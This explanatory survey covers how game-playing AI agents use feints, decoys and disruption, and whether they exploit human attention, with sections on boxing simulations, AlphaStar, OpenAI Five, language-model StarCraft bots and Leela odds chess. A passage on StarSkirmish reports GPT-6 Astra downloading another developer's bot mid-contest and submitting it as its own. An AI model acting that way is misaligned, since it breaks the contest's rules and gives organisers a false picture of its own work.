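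Each agent that feints has a second policy for this purpose beside its ordinary one. The program considers a feint when a valuable attack is physically possible but the ordinary policy is unlikely to choose it, because the opponent would probably counter it. It then simulates the feint, the attack and a few further steps, and gives the sequence a score. Leaving out some additional terms, the score is:

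0.67 × (*w*_f × reward during the feint + *w*_a × reward during the attack) + 0.33 × average reward afterwards

The weight *w*_f is small and *w*_a is large, because the feint is not meant to earn reward. The values 0.67 and 0.33 are starting points that change during training. The additional terms favour feints that lead to unfamiliar situations. The agent carries out the sequence if it scores higher than the ordinary policy over the same number of simulated steps. The feint policy then learns from the reward the whole sequence actually earned.

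This design avoids the earlier problem of agents giving up decoys before they learn the strike that should follow. It gives the agent the decoy and the strike as a unit, so the agent only has to learn which units to use and when.

Liu and Peng tested the method in a simulated boxing game with 22 moves, taken from a library of recorded human animations. They ran one-against-one and three-against-three matches with four common learning algorithms. In the duels, the two players usually earned similar rewards when neither could feint, but a player who alone could feint earned clearly more under all four algorithms. In the team matches, where teammates received separate rewards, the only player who could feint earned more than its three opponents and its two teammates.

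Liu and Peng supplied the feints as templates, so the experiment cannot show that agents discover feints by themselves. The opponents were also programs. Liu and Peng measured a gain in reward, but they show the rewards only as curves, without error bars. They did not measure how often the opponents defended against the wrong attack, so deception is only an inferred cause of the extra reward. The player with feints could also simulate several steps ahead before acting, which gave it another advantage. A fairer comparison would give its opponent the same simulator with ordinary combinations of punches. Against a person, the simulator would also need a model of how people respond to fake punches.

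Another test used a six-player game built from 888 AlphaStar policies. Adding feints cut the players' "exploitability" (the amount they could gain by switching to a best response) from about 0.097 to 0.049. But Liu and Peng calculated these figures with their own reward formula, which includes bonuses for unusual behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that feints would make a StarCraft agent stronger. It also doesn't show whether feints would fool a human.

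### A decoy that emerged in self-play

In a much simpler game, agents found a decoy without templates. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) sets five attackers against five guards on a small open field. The attackers start at the bottom and win if one reaches a fort at the top. The guards win if they kill all the attackers or keep them out until time runs out. Every agent can fire a short laser beam and observes the position, direction and speed of all the others. Teammates share one neural network, so any difference in their behaviour comes from their situation.

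The two teams trained against each other for one or two days on a laptop, and each new tactic on one side led to a counter on the other:

1. The agents moved and fired at random.
2. The guards learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, which killed anyone who approached.
3. The attackers came from all directions, and one of them slipped in from the side.
4. The guards spread out and stopped this.
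5. Most of the attackers advanced on the right while one held back on the left. The guards fired at the group on the right, and the lone attacker ran in.
6. The guards spread out more widely and stopped this as well.

Deka and Sycara call the fifth stage "Deceive". The reward contained nothing about decoys or playing different roles, so the agents discovered this diversion because it helped them win.

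The guards' network also had a form of limited attention. For each guard, it scored every living attacker and converted the scores into weights, using the same exponential rule as the earlier model of where a player looks next. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one attacker means less on the others. Five attackers with equal scores each get a weight of 20%. If one attacker's score rises by 2, its weight grows to 65% and the others drop to about 9% each. The network then added up its descriptions of the attackers in proportion to these weights, so information about a low-weight attacker contributed little to the guard's decision.

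Deka and Sycara plotted the weights for one guard during a successful diversion. At first the guard weighted the distant attackers about equally. The weight of one attacker increased as it advanced aggressively on the right. The weight of the lone attacker on the left rose only when that attacker was close to the fort, too late for the guard to stop it.

The plots are limited evidence of a machine version of human distraction because they come from a single guard in a selected sequence. The weights show which information the network emphasised, but they may not explain why the guard failed. A guard also has to turn to aim, so the diversion might have worked even if the network had weighted all the attackers equally. Researchers could test this by replacing the weights with a method that processes every attacker separately, then checking whether the diversion still emerges and still works.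 Deka and Sycara observed the decoy, but they did not report how often the attackers used it or how much it raised their chances of success.

Since the guards could see everything, the tactic is also closer to a multi-front attack than to a feint. The group on the right was a real threat, because any of its members would have won the game by reaching the fort. The tactic worked by keeping the guards busy and didn't depend on misleading them about where the attack would come.

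The guards' reply in the sixth stage fits the earlier argument that self-play trains opponents to resist tactics that work against them. Deka and Sycara then trained a new guard policy against all of the attackers' past strategies, choosing one at random for each game, and its reward rose steadily instead of swinging back and forth. An experimenter looking for decoys should examine agents from throughout training, because the final agents may face opponents that no longer fall for decoys.

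### Fighting-game agents against professionals

Agents have played professionals in one-on-one duels in the online game Blade & Soul. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes delaying the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which it gives as the average reaction time of professional players. Each decision takes effect two or three steps late, so the agents often have to commit before they can see what the opponent is doing. Feints should therefore have some value in self-play, by the same reasoning as in the small game above.

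The game's rules allow feints and decoys. Some skills stun the opponent, and others make a player briefly immune to stuns but then can't be used again for a while. A player could pretend to prepare a stun, wait until the opponent has used up the immunity and then stun them. This trick requires holding back available skills, which the agents could do. But the developers made the agents keep each movement decision for a full second, because this helped them learn, so the agents could not feint by stepping forward and back within a second.

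Three agents trained together for two weeks, the equivalent of four years of play. All three received rewards for winning and causing damage, but their other incentives differed. The aggressive agent received a larger penalty for every moment that passed and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent received neither penalty, and its rewards gave more weight to its own health than to damage to the opponent. The balanced agent's incentives fell between these two.

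The agents then played five professionals, two in preliminary tests and three at the game's 2018 world championship. The aggressive agent won 11 of 12 games, the balanced one 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10. In an interview after the preliminary tests, the developers learned that people often need short breaks between exchanges, which the aggressive agent did not allow.

Results against a program make this explanation more plausible. In 1,000 games each against an agent trained by ordinary self-play, the aggressive agent won 59.5%, slightly less than the balanced agent's 63.8% and the defensive agent's 63.2%, yet it was the strongest of the three against people. Something about the human players probably made constant pressure more effective, and their need for breaks is a reasonable candidate. But only five professionals took part, and those in the preliminary tests chose how many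 games to play against each agent. The professionals may also have had less practice against the aggressive style.

The aggressive agent did not learn to deny people their breaks. Its developers rewarded it for fast, close fighting and trained it against programs, which do not tire. If human fatigue explains its success, the agent benefited from a weakness that its training gave it no incentive to exploit. The paper does not report that the developers saw or counted any feints. One can infer only that the delay and the rules would have made feints useful.

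### Robots that fence and race

Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022), in *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a robot to defend in a simple form of fencing. The human and the robot face each other across an invisible target area, each holding a foam bat. The human earns a point for every hundredth of a second that their bat is inside the area, but loses ten points each time the robot's bat touches it there. If the robot leaves its own bat in the area for more than two seconds, the human gains ten points, so the robot cannot simply block the target. A game lasts 20 seconds.

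The robot learned in simulation by playing against an attacker that was also learning. In one study, ten people each played ten games against the learned policy and ten against a rule the researchers wrote. The rule moved the robot's bat between the target and the nearest part of the human's bat, with some random variation. People scored an average of 349 points against the learned policy and 384 against the rule. The difference in how quickly they improved was larger, with scores rising by about 16 points per game against the learned policy and about 30 against the rule. Four people described the rule as repetitive or predictable, and seven of the ten considered the learned policy more intelligent.

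An agent that feints would benefit from anything that slows human learning, because in the small game, an attacker who always feints loses its advantage once the human learns to wait. In an earlier study with 16 people, Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement over five games against any of four learned policies, although people who varied their tactics tended to reach higher scores. But the robot only defended, so the human had most of the opportunities to feint. The researchers did not measure or report feints by the robot, and people can struggle to improve against a policy simply because its movements vary.

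In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained pairs of racing drones with rewards for passing gates, doubled when the drone was in the lead, and a large bonus for finishing a lap first. Crashes and abrupt turns brought small penalties. The drones learned to overtake and block each other, although they were not directly rewarded for either. Unlike a feint, blocking works even if the opponent understands it, because it takes away space the opponent needs. The opponents in these races were other programs, and the researchers do not report feints.

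In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones against a varied league of earlier agents and then raced them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Flying alone, Schaepper finished all ten time trials without a collision. In five races against one autonomous drone, he completed only 53% of the course on average before crashing, while the drone finished every race. His best first lap was faster in these races, at 6.06 seconds compared with 6.63 alone.

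Geles and colleagues attribute the crashes to competitive pressure, since Schaepper was usually behind and took increasing risks to catch up. An opponent could exploit this tendency, but the drone did not need to, because it was faster and could provoke the risks just by staying in front. Its best time for three laps alone was 16.1 seconds, compared with Schaepper's 17.1. The drone trained only against programs, so it could not have learned how people respond to falling behind.

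The drone's network did learn to anticipate other drones' movements, which a feint would require. When the researchers examined how it valued positions, they found low values both near the other drones and ahead of them, along their likely paths. An agent that anticipates others in this way can be fooled by a drone that seems to be heading for one line and then takes another. Feints could be worth learning against such opponents, but Geles and colleagues report only blocking, yielding and overtaking.

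### Robots that box and play table tennis

*RoboStriker* (2026) trains humanoid robots to box through fictitious self-play, in which an agent learns to beat a mixture of its opponents' past strategies. The robots first learn stable, human-like movements so that they can try out tactics without constantly falling over. In a tournament between eight versions, this method won more often than the alternatives, and its agents learned to slip a punch and then hit back. This exploits an opponent's commitment to a punch, but it isn't a feint, because the agent doesn't trick the opponent into punching. Like the work on boxing programs with ready-made feints, the paper provides no evidence about human opponents.

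In table tennis, a player can win points by sending the ball where the opponent least expects it. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, gave a humanoid robot one network for hitting the ball to a chosen spot and another for choosing the spot. They kept the first network fixed while training the second by self-play to choose among nine areas of the table. They rewarded the second network for winning points and making legal, accurate shots, with no bonus for moving the opponent around.

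In simulation, the learned policy won 89% of points against a player who always aimed at the centre, 82% against one who aimed at random and 73% against one who always aimed as far from the opponent as possible. All of them used the same hitting network, so these differences came from the choice of target rather than better strokes. When the researchers changed one input at a time, the robot tended to aim away from the opponent's current position and from its own previous target. The second habit could catch an opponent who is still recovering from the last shot.

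The robot then beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. The player's rising score may mean they were learning the robot's habits, but three games are too few to tell. The robot could not adapt to the player. It received the opponent's position but not their posture or intended movement, and kept no record of how a particular person played. It also could not use a classic table tennis feint, which requires disguising one stroke as another. The network that chose the target had no control over how the stroke looked, and nothing rewarded the hitting network for hiding its aim. Dong and colleagues therefore measured an advantage from clever placement but found no evidence of feints.

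The strongest table tennis robot is Sony AI's Ace. *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) reports that Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. Its network can play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three kinds of spin, and the system chooses randomly among them during a match to be less predictable. This resembles the mixing in the small game above, but the developers decided that Ace should vary its shots.

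Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist once ranked fifth in the world, lost to Ace. She said she could not predict where the ball would go because Ace moves into position early, stops and only then hits. She thinks most strong human players do the same. In the terms of the sport research described earlier, Ace hides true information instead of giving false information.

Ace's stillness before a shot probably comes from a training reward rather than learned deception. Sony AI added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and reaching a good hitting position in time, because professionals' shots left less time to react. The developers describe no reward for misleading the opponent. They did add professionals' shots to the training data, but a robot learns from these how people hit the ball, while a feint depends on where people expect the next ball to go.

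Hirano also missed the psychological side of a match. She can exploit a human opponent by guessing what they expect from her last serve, or by attacking harder when they seem discouraged. She found that none of this worked on Ace, which started afresh after a mistake. To measure how well Ace hides its shots, researchers could show professionals videos of shots by Ace and by human players, stop each video just before the racket meets the ball, and ask where the shot will go.

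## What happened when StarCraft and Dota agents met human players?

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-documented case of a learning agent playing professionals at a game where players can't attend to everything at once. An early version, which didn't have to move a camera to see different parts of the map, won all ten of its games. A prototype that did have to move a camera then lost to a player who kept interrupting it. The final version, which also used a camera and had tighter limits on its actions, played anonymously online.

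### Ten games without a camera

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, a week later, five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Both sides always played Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg, another race, so MaNa's games are the better test.

MaNa saw one screen at a time, while AlphaStar received a list of every unit on the map that the fog of war did not hide. Korzekwa thinks this made it easier for AlphaStar to control units in distant places at once, which it did very effectively against MaNa.

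The best-known example involves Stalkers, walking machines that can learn to teleport a short distance. In one game, AlphaStar directed groups of Stalkers in three places at once and beat an army with many Immortals, which usually defeat Stalkers. Synced (2019) describes a fight between small groups of Stalkers when the two players had almost equal resources. The commentator Artosis said that whoever controlled their Stalkers better would come out ahead, and AlphaStar did.

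Part of this advantage came from good unit control, which would have helped even if MaNa had seen everything. Suppose ten Stalkers face an enemy that destroys one each second by concentrating its fire. If nobody rescues them, they fire for 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 Stalker-seconds in total. If a player teleports each one backwards just before it dies, and it keeps firing from there, all ten fire for the full ten seconds, or 100 Stalker-seconds, and do nearly twice the damage.

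MaNa's limited attention probably mattered as well. A professional can control one group of units this carefully, but in a fight in three places, the other two groups are left without direction. With the same skill, MaNa would have lost less if he could have watched all three places at once.

The three-sided attack may have overloaded MaNa's attention, but that doesn't show that AlphaStar had learned to overload people. It trained against agents that also read the whole map, so it could not make them look the wrong way. At most, it could make them run short of commands. The developers said in an online question session that they had capped the agents at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and 300 over any minute. An agent could therefore give 50 commands in a five-second burst, enough to handle several small fights.

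DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had an implicit focus of attention because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like TLO and MaNa. But when MaNa moved his camera to his base, he lost sight of the battle, whereas AlphaStar could give an order at its base and still receive complete information about the battle. Scientific American reported that critics considered the matches unfair.

Early in AlphaStar's training, agents favoured risky all-out attacks. Later strategies included sacrificing two Oracles, flying units that hunt workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy. This is the clearest case of harassment that DeepMind describes, and it arose in games between agents. An agent with a full view of the map would have noticed the Oracles at once, so the tactic probably worked by killing workers and interrupting income rather than by distracting the opponent. Another strategy was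 to build more workers than usual, which also makes a base less vulnerable to such raids.

### The live game

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind announced these results in a live broadcast, and MaNa played one more game. This time, the agent had to move a camera to see and act on different parts of the map. It had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him.

The Escapist describes how MaNa won. AlphaStar was marching a much larger army towards his base. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but not win the game. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. When the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away, and when it set off again, he brought them back. AlphaStar responded the same way each time, until MaNa had built an army strong enough to beat it.

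If the march takes 40 seconds each way, each raid delays the attacking army by 80 seconds, and four raids delay it by more than five minutes. MaNa can keep producing units during that time while risking only two. A human opponent would soon have left a few soldiers at home, built defences, made flying units to chase the raiders, or ignored the raids and finished the attack.

MaNa's raids were disruption in the sense used here, but AlphaStar detected every raid and sent far too many units to meet it, whereas a distracted human notices a raid late or not at all. The raids resembled a feint that draws an army to the wrong side of the map, except that they would have done real damage if ignored.

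It is unclear how much the camera contributed to the loss. Korzekwa thinks it was a main cause, together with the shorter training. He noticed that this agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces, which would make sense if it struggled to look at both places. The Escapist doubts that the camera decided the game, and notes that AlphaStar had tended to keep its army together in the earlier matches too. DeepMind had also trained a new agent without a camera, so repeating MaNa's raids against it would have been a good test. If that agent had also sent its whole army home, the problem would have been its priorities rather than the camera.

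The problem did not show up in DeepMind's internal ratings. The camera version was rated above 7,000 on a scale meant to match Blizzard's player ratings, almost as high as the version without a camera and well above DeepMind's estimates for both professionals. But these ratings came from games against other agents. If few of those agents raided as MaNa did, an agent could reach a high rating without learning to respond sensibly.

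The Escapist attributes the loss to AlphaStar's inability to learn during a game. The network's parameters did stay fixed, but AlphaStar also had a memory of the game so far. It could in principle have responded differently to a fourth raid than to the first, if training had rewarded that.

MaNa, by contrast, found and exploited the weakness within a single game. He had played AlphaStar five times before, but each time against a different agent, so he had little chance to study any one of them. In the live game, he found an action that made the agent repeat the same mistake every time, so he could again rely on forcing mistakes.

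### The limits on the final version

DeepMind then worked with professional players on stricter conditions for a new AlphaStar that could play all three races. Vinyals and colleagues write that its camera "naturally imposes an economy of attention", because the agent has to choose which area to see fully and act on.

AlphaStar's camera restriction was looser than a human player's. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals said that AlphaStar could not act outside its camera view, but the scientific paper describes a narrower rule that applied only to certain actions, such as constructing a building. The agent could select its own units anywhere and send them to places off screen more accurately than a person can. For units on screen, it also received information that people must remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy could fire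 again. TLO, who advised the project and co-wrote the paper, thought the agent did not seem to use the extra control. The developers attribute this to its training on human games.

Camera moves also counted towards the limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds, so looking at the base and back used two of the 22, in addition to any orders the agent gave there. But one agent action could include selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions. The cap of 264 agent actions a minute could therefore appear as almost 800 APM.

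AlphaStar's reactions had two sources of delay. In live play, about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The other source was the wait until the next observation, which averaged 370 milliseconds. The average hides how long it could take to notice a raid, because a raid is more likely to begin during a long wait than a short one. If *W* is the length of a wait, the average time left when something happens at a random moment is

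E[*W*²] / (2 E[*W*])

If every wait lasted 370 milliseconds, an average of 185 milliseconds would remain when a raid began, and the agent would react after about 295 milliseconds in all. If nine waits in ten lasted 200 milliseconds and the tenth lasted 1,900, the average wait would still be 370, but just over half of all raids would begin during a long one, and the average reaction would take about 650 milliseconds. Both patterns are hypothetical, but the agent's real waits did vary.

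This is still quick compared with a person absorbed in a battle elsewhere. AlphaStar also could not overlook a dot on the minimap as a person can. The limits therefore made the agent choose where to act much more than they made it miss things, although TLO thought it did miss some.

### How much the limits mattered

Vinyals and colleagues measured how a camera restriction affected agents trained only to imitate human games. Against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, these agents won 96% of games without the restriction and 87% with it. The restriction could hurt an agent more against someone like MaNa, because a scripted opponent doesn't choose its attacks to exploit the agent's limited view. Reinforcement learning might also teach an agent to use the camera better than imitation alone does.

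The researchers also trained a separate agent under each of several action limits. They tested only Protoss against Protoss on one map, with a smaller training run than the final AlphaStar had. Each rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents.

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Internal rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
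| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

The agent with the normal limit should win nearly two-thirds of its games against the agent with no limit, based on the paper's conversion from ratings to results. Faster agents may have focused on unit control at the expense of strategy, and TLO noticed something similar in the full-sized system. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the restrictions, AlphaStar often favoured one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that it explored the game more deeply once it was slower.

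The agent with half the normal action limit played almost exactly as well as the one with the full limit, so actions were apparently not very scarce near that level. A raid that makes an agent spend a few extra actions gains little if the agent can do without half its usual actions. Forcing an opponent to use up actions would probably have been more useful in training if the limit had been around a quarter or a tenth of normal. The result is not conclusive, because an agent that copes with fewer actions on average may still run out during a sudden attack on two fronts.

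Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he wanted AlphaStar to make decisions such as withdrawing units it could not currently control well and returning to them later. An agent that does this is managing its own attention. It could use the same skill against an opponent if it learned to recognise when they had too much to do, but the action limits do not require it to learn this about people.

### Anonymous games online

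The final AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, in 2019. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing the agent. AlphaStar played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. Its highest rating, 6,275 as Protoss, was slightly below TLO's average of roughly 6,335 over 200 recent games.

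These samples are small. Winning 18 of 30 games is compatible with a true win rate between about 42% and 75%. The ratings are more informative than the raw win rates because they account for each opponent's strength, but they combine everything that contributes to winning. They don't show how many games AlphaStar won by attacking on several fronts, or whether those attacks would have failed against people who could watch the whole map.

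AlphaStar played at closer to human speed than it had in the first matches. Blizzard's measure of effective actions leaves out most redundant clicks. By this measure, AlphaStar averaged 187 actions a minute as Protoss, compared with 165 for human players, but its peak rate was lower than theirs. Its averages for the other two races were also slightly above the human ones.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the agent in anonymous games to measure its strength under stable conditions. They state that this test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit the agent if they played it repeatedly. The researchers had to stop testing an earlier version after players identified it, and they used several accounts to keep the final version anonymous.

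This leaves open whether a trick like MaNa's would still have worked. By then, AlphaStar had trained against the league's exploiters. In one game that TLO showed Rock Paper Shotgun, AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall. Vinyals attributed this largely to exploiters, which would have slipped through the gap. But exploiters could teach AlphaStar to resist only the tricks they discovered. MaNa said in DeepMind's announcement that, as a professional, he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. The professionals' improving results against ROA-Star suggest that anonymous single games can make an agent look harder to exploit than it is.

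AlphaStar also did not know who its opponents were, so it could not use earlier games to learn which of them overreacted to raids. At most, it could have learned this within a single game of about ten minutes.

In their published comments, the professionals said little about attacks on their attention. TLO praised AlphaStar's judgement of when to fight and when to retreat, while Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer stressed its speed and strange strategies. Neither described it as deliberately overloading him. Distracting opponents is central to how professionals play, so they might well have mentioned a talent for it in AlphaStar, but a few short quotations in a company's announcement are weak evidence that the agent lacked one.

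DeepMind released replays of all the Battle.net games, which could provide better evidence. Researchers could use the recorded camera movements to check whether AlphaStar's raids began unusually often while the opponent was looking elsewhere. Even that pattern might not show that AlphaStar had learned to exploit distraction, because players look at the main battle most of the time, so raids elsewhere will often begin while they are looking away by chance.

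### Dota and League of Legends

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each player controls one hero. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a few days, and it won 7,215 games and lost 42. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net, these players knew they were playing an AI and could try again, so the result is some evidence that OpenAI Five's weaknesses were hard to find quickly.

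Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five's task was easier than AlphaStar's in several ways. The matches used a subset of the heroes and simplified some rules, and programmers had written parts of the agents' behaviour by hand. The agents also had no camera restriction, so each could use information from anywhere its team could see. A human Dota player sees the whole map in miniature but has to move the camera to see a distant fight in detail.

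OpenAI gave its Dota agents a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds. That is close to a person's simple reaction time, but people take longer to choose a response, and even longer to notice something on another part of the map. The delay therefore matched human reflexes much better than human attention.

Divided attention is also harder to exploit in Dota. A lone StarCraft player has to deal with three raids in turn, but a Dota team has five people, each with their own camera, so three defenders can already be watching when attacks come in three places. The team's difficulty is agreeing on who should go where. Five agents with the same information and training have much less need to discuss this, so their advantage in a scattered fight could come from coordination rather than from anything they had learned about human distraction.

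In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed stricter conditions for a match between xAI's model Grok 5 and a leading human team at League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota. The model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and would react and click no faster than a person. These limits address the main objections to the early AlphaStar and OpenAI Five matches. If an agent still won by attacking in several places, speed and a full view of the map would be less likely explanations, but experimenters would need to examine its training to know whether it had learned the tactic from human weaknesses.

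### Language models that write StarCraft bots

By 2026, general-purpose language models had entered StarCraft contests in two roles. Some wrote a program, or bot, before the game, and the bot then played without them. Others played the game themselves, reading its state and sending commands while it ran.

StarSkirmish is a contest of the first kind. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a version in which each model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss in the original StarCraft. The model can run practice games, read summaries of them and revise its code. Each model does this five times, and each finished bot plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people.

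OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among nine models in October 2026, but its bots won just 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The best predictor of a model's score was how often it had practised against strong opponents during its hour. GPT-6 Astra began practising against strong opponents early, while its bot was still losing to them.

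The same models might do better with more time, but more practice against these 13 opponents would not teach them about human attention, because the opponents are all programs that can give orders to every unit without moving a camera.

An incident in early October shows why it matters who wrote a bot's code. During a live StarSkirmish contest, GPT-6 Astra was doing badly against Anthropic's Claude and Pluto, a human-written bot. According to 凤凰网's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed in 2020, and entered its code in the contest. Kai McPheeters, the organiser, removed the copied code and let the model continue. In the benchmark published on 15 October, the models had no internet access.

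GPT-6 Astra had found a way around the contest rather than a weakness in an opponent. If the copied bot had raided its opponents' workers cleverly, Nielsen would have deserved the credit. Likewise, human players would deserve the credit for any raids that AlphaStar copied from their games.

### Language models that play

Ben Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches in which language models played the original StarCraft live against each other. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, won all 18 of its games when it used the Astra model at a high reasoning setting. Swerdlow nevertheless judged that no model played beyond beginner level and that a human beginner with a simple early attack would have beaten them all.

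The models did prove very vulnerable to disruption. Codex often sent a single Probe, the Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. A Probe is a very weak fighter, but the opposing model often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in that time. This is close to pure disruption, where a raid halts the opponent's whole economy while destroying almost nothing.

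Here, the time the models spent reasoning limited their attention. Older models tended to treat the game as turn-based, and lost units while they were reasoning. In one game, Grok 4.6 produced more than 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, but in 43 minutes it sent only six batches of commands and built no fighting units.

Thinking longer was not always a disadvantage, however. With Astra, Codex averaged 25.7 commands a minute at the low reasoning setting and won 14 of 18 games. At the highest setting in the table, it averaged 12.6 and won all 18. An older model, 5.6 Sol, won 11 games at its highest setting and 12 at its lowest, a difference that could easily be chance. More reasoning probably helps when the better decisions outweigh the delay.

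Codex sometimes created separate assistants to run the economy, produce the army and command it, which should have let it handle several tasks at once. But the assistants communicated little, and the one in command often sent each new soldier straight into battle, unaware of the larger army the others were planning. Codex coordinated the assistants much better when Swerdlow helped direct it.

Codex's Probe attacks worked on opponents that were slower than human players. A person can usually send a few workers to chase off a Probe within seconds, then return to building. Codex gives 12.6 commands a minute, or roughly one every five seconds, while a player at 180 actions per minute gives about 15 in that time. A professional typically stays on one part of the map for about two and a half seconds, so a model playing at Codex's pace could not time a raid to fit that interval.

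A bot can act within that window, but the language model that wrote it does not run during the game and so cannot assess what the opponent is paying attention to. Between games, developers could have a model analyze recordings of a person's play and write new instructions for a fast bot.

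## Can a learner exploit human weaknesses rather than just play better?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five beat people, but they trained against other agents, so their victories don't show that they learned to exploit human weaknesses. In chess and some laboratory tasks, researchers have trained programs against imitations of people, then tested the programs on real people. These settings are much simpler than StarCraft, but they provide better evidence of exploitation.

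The chess programs are versions of Leela, an engine that volunteers built on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. They play "odds" games, in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing. A bot without its queen would lose to sound play, so it can win only if its opponent makes serious mistakes. A strong engine could wait for those mistakes, but to exploit people, it has to choose moves that they tend to answer badly, even if a perfect opponent would punish those moves.

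### Why an engine that expects perfect replies does worse

Suppose a bot that is a queen down can either set a trap or play a quiet move. After the trap, one reply wins easily for the human, and any other reply gives the bot a 60% chance of winning. After the quiet move, the bot has a 10% chance whatever the human does. An engine that scores each move against the best reply values the trap at zero and plays the quiet move. But if the human finds the winning reply only 40% of the time, the bot wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of games by setting the trap. The trap is the better choice whenever people miss the winning reply more than one time in six.

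Leela chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. It starts with moves that its neural network rates as plausible and returns more often to those that work out well for the side making them, so the longer it searches, the better the replies it assumes the opponent will make. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that prevents this. The program searches the opponent's replies normally at first, then freezes the proportions in which it has tried them. If six of its first ten tries were replies that fall for a trap and four were the winning reply, it keeps sampling them six to four, however badly falling for the trap turns out for the opponent. It still searches its own moves normally.

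Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More search normally makes a chess engine stronger, but at these odds, ordinary search won less often with 20,000 positions than with 800, probably because the longer search found the refutations of the bot's own traps. An agent that exploits an opponent's limits should stop favouring a tactic once the opponent no longer has those limits, and ordinary search does this as its simulated opponent gets stronger.

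Joshi reports that frozen replies added about 150 rating points in online games against people, enough to turn an even score into about 70%. But when both sides used the method in self-play and froze the replies after a single try, each took risks that a good opponent could punish, so decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to one. With ordinary search, most games were draws.

### Training against simulated people

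Freezing the replies makes the simulated opponent fallible, but it doesn't show which mistakes people make. For the first year, the developers relied on a setting called Contempt, which models the opponent as weaker than the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* explains that this worked less well the more pieces were missing. Without its bishops, the ordinary network seemed to play as if they were still on the board.

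Specially trained networks were much stronger. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots and tests new versions, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training each network took between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically between a normal Leela network that gave odds and a human-like network such as Maia. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, says in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours during training. The new network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, so the search can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

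The developers kept the number of games this low by starting from a network that already played well. Kaufman estimates that starting from scratch would take millions of games.

### Results against strong players

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match between Leela and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela played without one knight, and each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two, a score of 83%. Komodo Dragon, another leading engine, had scored 33% in three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses. The engines and the opponents both differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to training against simulated people.

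In late 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that its knight-odds bot played at or above the level of a strong grandmaster. The queen-odds bot performed at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time control. Each pawn's worth of missing material lowered the rating by about 70 points, so the loss of a queen, worth nine pawns, lowered it by about 630. By December 2025, the bots had played a million games on Lichess, almost 700,000 of them at queen odds.

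Kaufman then offered prizes to strong players, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the first challenge, Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games, and Kaufman decided to allow an extra second per move. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so in an average win the change gave them more than 70 seconds on top of the original 180.

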